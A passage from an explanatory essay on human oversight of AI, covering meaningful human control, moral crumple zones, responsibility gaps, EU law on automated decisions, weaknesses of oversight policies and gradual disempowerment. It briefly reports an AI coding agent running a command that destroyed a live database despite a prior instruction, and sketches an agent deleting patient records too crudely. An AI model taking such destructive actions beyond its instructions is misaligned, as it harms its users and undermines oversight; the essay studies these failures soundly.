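Authority may also be hard to take back. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and may gradually become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article offers no measurements of lawyers, and the two main studies of doctors have conflicting results on whether skill declines. But a firm that no longer employs anyone who can draft a contract will struggle to stop using the program, regardless of its rules. A firm that is unsure whether a program is better than its staff therefore has a reason to test the program before letting the staff go.

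One objection to worrying about lost skills is that people have given up many of them without regret. Few accountants can still do long division quickly, and this does little harm. Losing a skill matters more when the tool that replaces it sometimes fails, when its failures are hard to notice, and when no other tool can do the job.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 called for people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force as weapons became more autonomous. Many governments liked the phrase, but nobody had worked out in detail what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

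They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. They give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results therefore don't show that a system is tracking the right thing.

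The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a clinic's administrator asks an AI agent to remove duplicate patient records. The agent looks for pairs with the same name and date of birth, then shows her the prompt "Delete 212 duplicate records?", and she clicks "approve".

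She wants every patient to keep a complete history. That is a reason to keep both records if two different patients share a name and birthday, but the agent would delete one. It therefore fails to track her reason, even if the clinic has no such patients and the deletion does no harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking will be imperfect and that people have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A clinic should set a stricter threshold than a shop cleaning up its mailing list.

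Tracing may also fail. The administrator knows that the clinic will hold her responsible, but not how the agent recognises a duplicate. The engineers who built the agent know its matching can go wrong but assume customers check for errors. If she could easily have inspected the 212 pairs, she was at least in a position to understand. Otherwise, nobody meets both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with weapons, where programmers know a system's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate what it can do.

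So her approval doesn't establish meaningful control, nor is it necessary for it. The clinic's records manager could test the agent on a copy of the data, make it skip pairs with different addresses, and accept responsibility for the results. The agent could then delete records without asking and still meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that an operator must always approve each attack shortly before it happens, though they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to do without such approval.

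The database case probably met the tracing condition, because Grigorev teaches Terraform and accepted the blame. It failed the tracking condition because the agent proposed the command even though the state file listed the live platform he wanted to keep.

An action can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in meaningful control of it, which is why the commander is guilty. People can also disagree about whose reasons a system should track. For example, a hospital's purchasing program might respond perfectly to the finance director's reasons and not at all to the nurses'.

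### Too much blame and too little

The administrator could easily end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system's failure can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

Passi and Singh think users of AI agents face this risk. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt at any point. Passi and Singh object that a pause button does not help people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They think users can intervene in time only if they understand the system well enough, can see its actions and can control its behaviour.

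But the person nearest to a failure is sometimes at fault. The Royal Majesty's second officer had plenty of time to check the ship's position and gave the master a false report, so investigators could reasonably criticise him as well as the equipment and the company. To decide whether someone is in a moral crumple zone, we have to compare the blame they receive with what they could have done. Excusing operators altogether might also give them less reason to check, although the experiments on accountability had mixed results.

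In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is fairly to blame for what a machine does. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its user could have predicted, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame either of them.

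One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to rely on something unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with settling an important question by tossing a coin, since the person who tosses it cannot blame the coin for the result. People can also be responsible because of an earlier decision, as when a driver gets drunk and then causes an accident that he is too drunk to avoid.

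This reply works if someone knew, or should have known, the kind of risk they were taking. It is weaker if a company described a system as reliable and its customers had no practical way to check, though the company may then be responsible for that description. A law that makes companies pay for damage regardless of fault can compensate victims, but it does not show that anyone did wrong.

Both problems can arise from the same event. Even if nobody is fairly to blame for a lost patient record, the clinic may blame the administrator because her name is on the approval.

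### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. Laux gives the example of a university that uses software to recommend which applicants to admit. If an employee makes the final decision, Article 22 may not apply, even if they accept every recommendation. Official guidance tries to prevent this by requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender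 "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The court thus considered what determined the decision in practice as well as who had the formal right to make it.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, designers must make human oversight possible in high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, lending and policing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* quotes the requirement that people be able to oversee these systems "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

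For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's flight simulator study, adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors. But those pairs worked together, and separate checks may be more independent.

During the drafting of the Act, the European Parliament proposed that people should not intervene where this would increase risks or worsen the system's performance. The final text left this out. The proposal would have accommodated the case for machine authority, but it would also have required overseers to know in advance when intervening would be a mistake.

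These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies may also make matters worse, because a human overseer lends legitimacy to a faulty algorithm and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it.

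Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Laux accepts much of this criticism but thinks better institutions can make overseers more useful. Democracies do not assume officials are competent and honest, so they limit terms, divide powers and let courts review decisions. Laux would apply similar distrust to AI overseers, for example by requiring them to justify their decisions, limiting their time in the post and having them make some decisions collectively. Laux also separates overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect from those who review it later. An auditor reviewing last month's decisions cannot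 prevent them, but she is under less time pressure and can see patterns a caseworker would miss.

Another answer is to test whether overseers can do the job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* recommends stress tests that take people's incentives into account. A regulator could, for instance, plant errors in a hiring system's recommendations and require reviewers to catch a certain proportion. This would show much more about the reviewers' ability to oversee the system than a certificate from a course on automation bias.

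The experiments only partly support Green. Participants missed many errors, but the number they missed depended on conditions that an employer can change, such as rewards and feedback. Oversight can therefore be improved, but probably not much by a policy that simply orders overseers to be vigilant. Green's alternative also depends on human judgment, since officials and members of the public would have to assess the evidence about an algorithm, though they would have more time than an overseer with a queue of cases.

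### When institutions compete

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could leave no one in a position to decide how much authority a machine should have. They suggest that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of what these institutions need, they will have less reason to respond to what people want. According to the summary by Chin and colleagues, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", without any AI system seizing power.

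A simple example shows how competition could have this effect. Two insurers use AI to settle claims, and both pay staff to check the results. If both keep the checks, each earns a profit of 10. If only one drops them, it can lower its prices and earns 12, while the other earns 6. If both drop them, each earns 8. Whatever its rival does, each insurer earns more without the checks, so both drop them and end up with 8 instead of 10. (The figures are invented.)

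Each insurer's managers would still have the right to overrule the AI, but they would be under too much pressure to use it often. If banks, newspapers and ministries faced the same pressure, authority drift could occur across a whole society. Changes in one place could also reinforce changes in another. For example, a government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies might pay less attention to voters who wanted to restrict those companies.

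One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, so if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners could tell them to stop. But even if the insurers' AI obeyed perfectly, both companies would still drop their checks, because neither can change what its rival does. Ownership is also a formal right, and the argument is about whether such rights would still have much effect.

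Governments can change what all competitors do at once. A law requiring both insurers to keep their checks would raise each one's profit from 8 to 10. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, but regulators still grounded the 737 MAX and required changes before it could fly again. This is a serious objection, though regulators grounded the plane because two had crashed. A gradual loss of influence might never produce an event that forces regulators to act. Governments that compete with each other may also hesitate to restrict their own companies.

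Chin and colleagues also mention the view that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. One could say the same of the economy, which nobody runs. But workers who can strike and taxpayers whom a government needs have some influence, and that influence could shrink.

The weakest part of the argument is its evidence. The argument depends on AI replacing most of what institutions need from people, and on new sources of influence not making up for the loss. The insurance example shows how the mechanism could work with chosen numbers. Nobody has shown that it is already at work across institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for ways to measure human influence.

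### Comparing the remedies

People who want to keep authority from drifting have several options. The evidence for each is of a different kind.

| Remedy | Best available evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans instead of steps | Records of use | Whether people reject the bad plans |
| Explicit handover | Observation of crews, and accident reports | How many errors it prevents |
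| Regular practice without the tool | Studies of skill loss, which conflict | How much practice is enough |
| Limits on what the machine may decide | Tests and service records of Auto-GCAS | Whether limits work as well for open-ended tasks |

Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands, so approving plans probably makes better use of their attention. They also have fewer decisions to make, which should help if people tire of prompts. But a sensible plan can contain a dangerous step, as "remove the duplicates" did for Grigorev. Passi and Singh recommend deliberate points of friction, where the user has to stop and look, instead of constant prompts or none. One example would be a separate prompt for anything that cannot be undone. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

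An explicit handover makes it clear who has authority, as the spoken transfer of the conn did on the Palau. Since the Überlingen collision, pilots and controllers have had a rule for whose instructions come first. But a handover does not make the new person ready to take over. An agent that announces "you are now in control" after an hour of work may leave its user in charge of something they don't understand. Auto-GCAS avoids most of this problem by returning control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. An agent could stop at a point where nothing is half finished and list what it has changed.

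Bainbridge recommended regular practice without automation in 1983, and the World Economic Forum article proposes it for people who work with AI. If skills decline without use, practice should help, but no trial in the earlier sections compared people who practised with people who did not. A patient might also reasonably object to being a doctor's practice case if a program is much more accurate than the doctor. Simulators and old cases with known answers avoid this problem, though a doctor who does well on them may still defer to the program when a real patient is waiting.

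The evidence is strongest for limits, but it comes mainly from one narrow task. Auto-GCAS can act only when a crash is imminent, and engineers could test that condition thousands of times. A coding agent works in so many situations that nobody can list every harmful action in advance. A rule against deleting a live database is still useful if the software enforces it. Grigorev's advance instruction did not stop the command, but an account without permission to delete the database would have.

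Organisations also have to maintain limits as systems change. For instance, someone who had approved MCAS under its original limit would have needed to know that Boeing later raised that limit.
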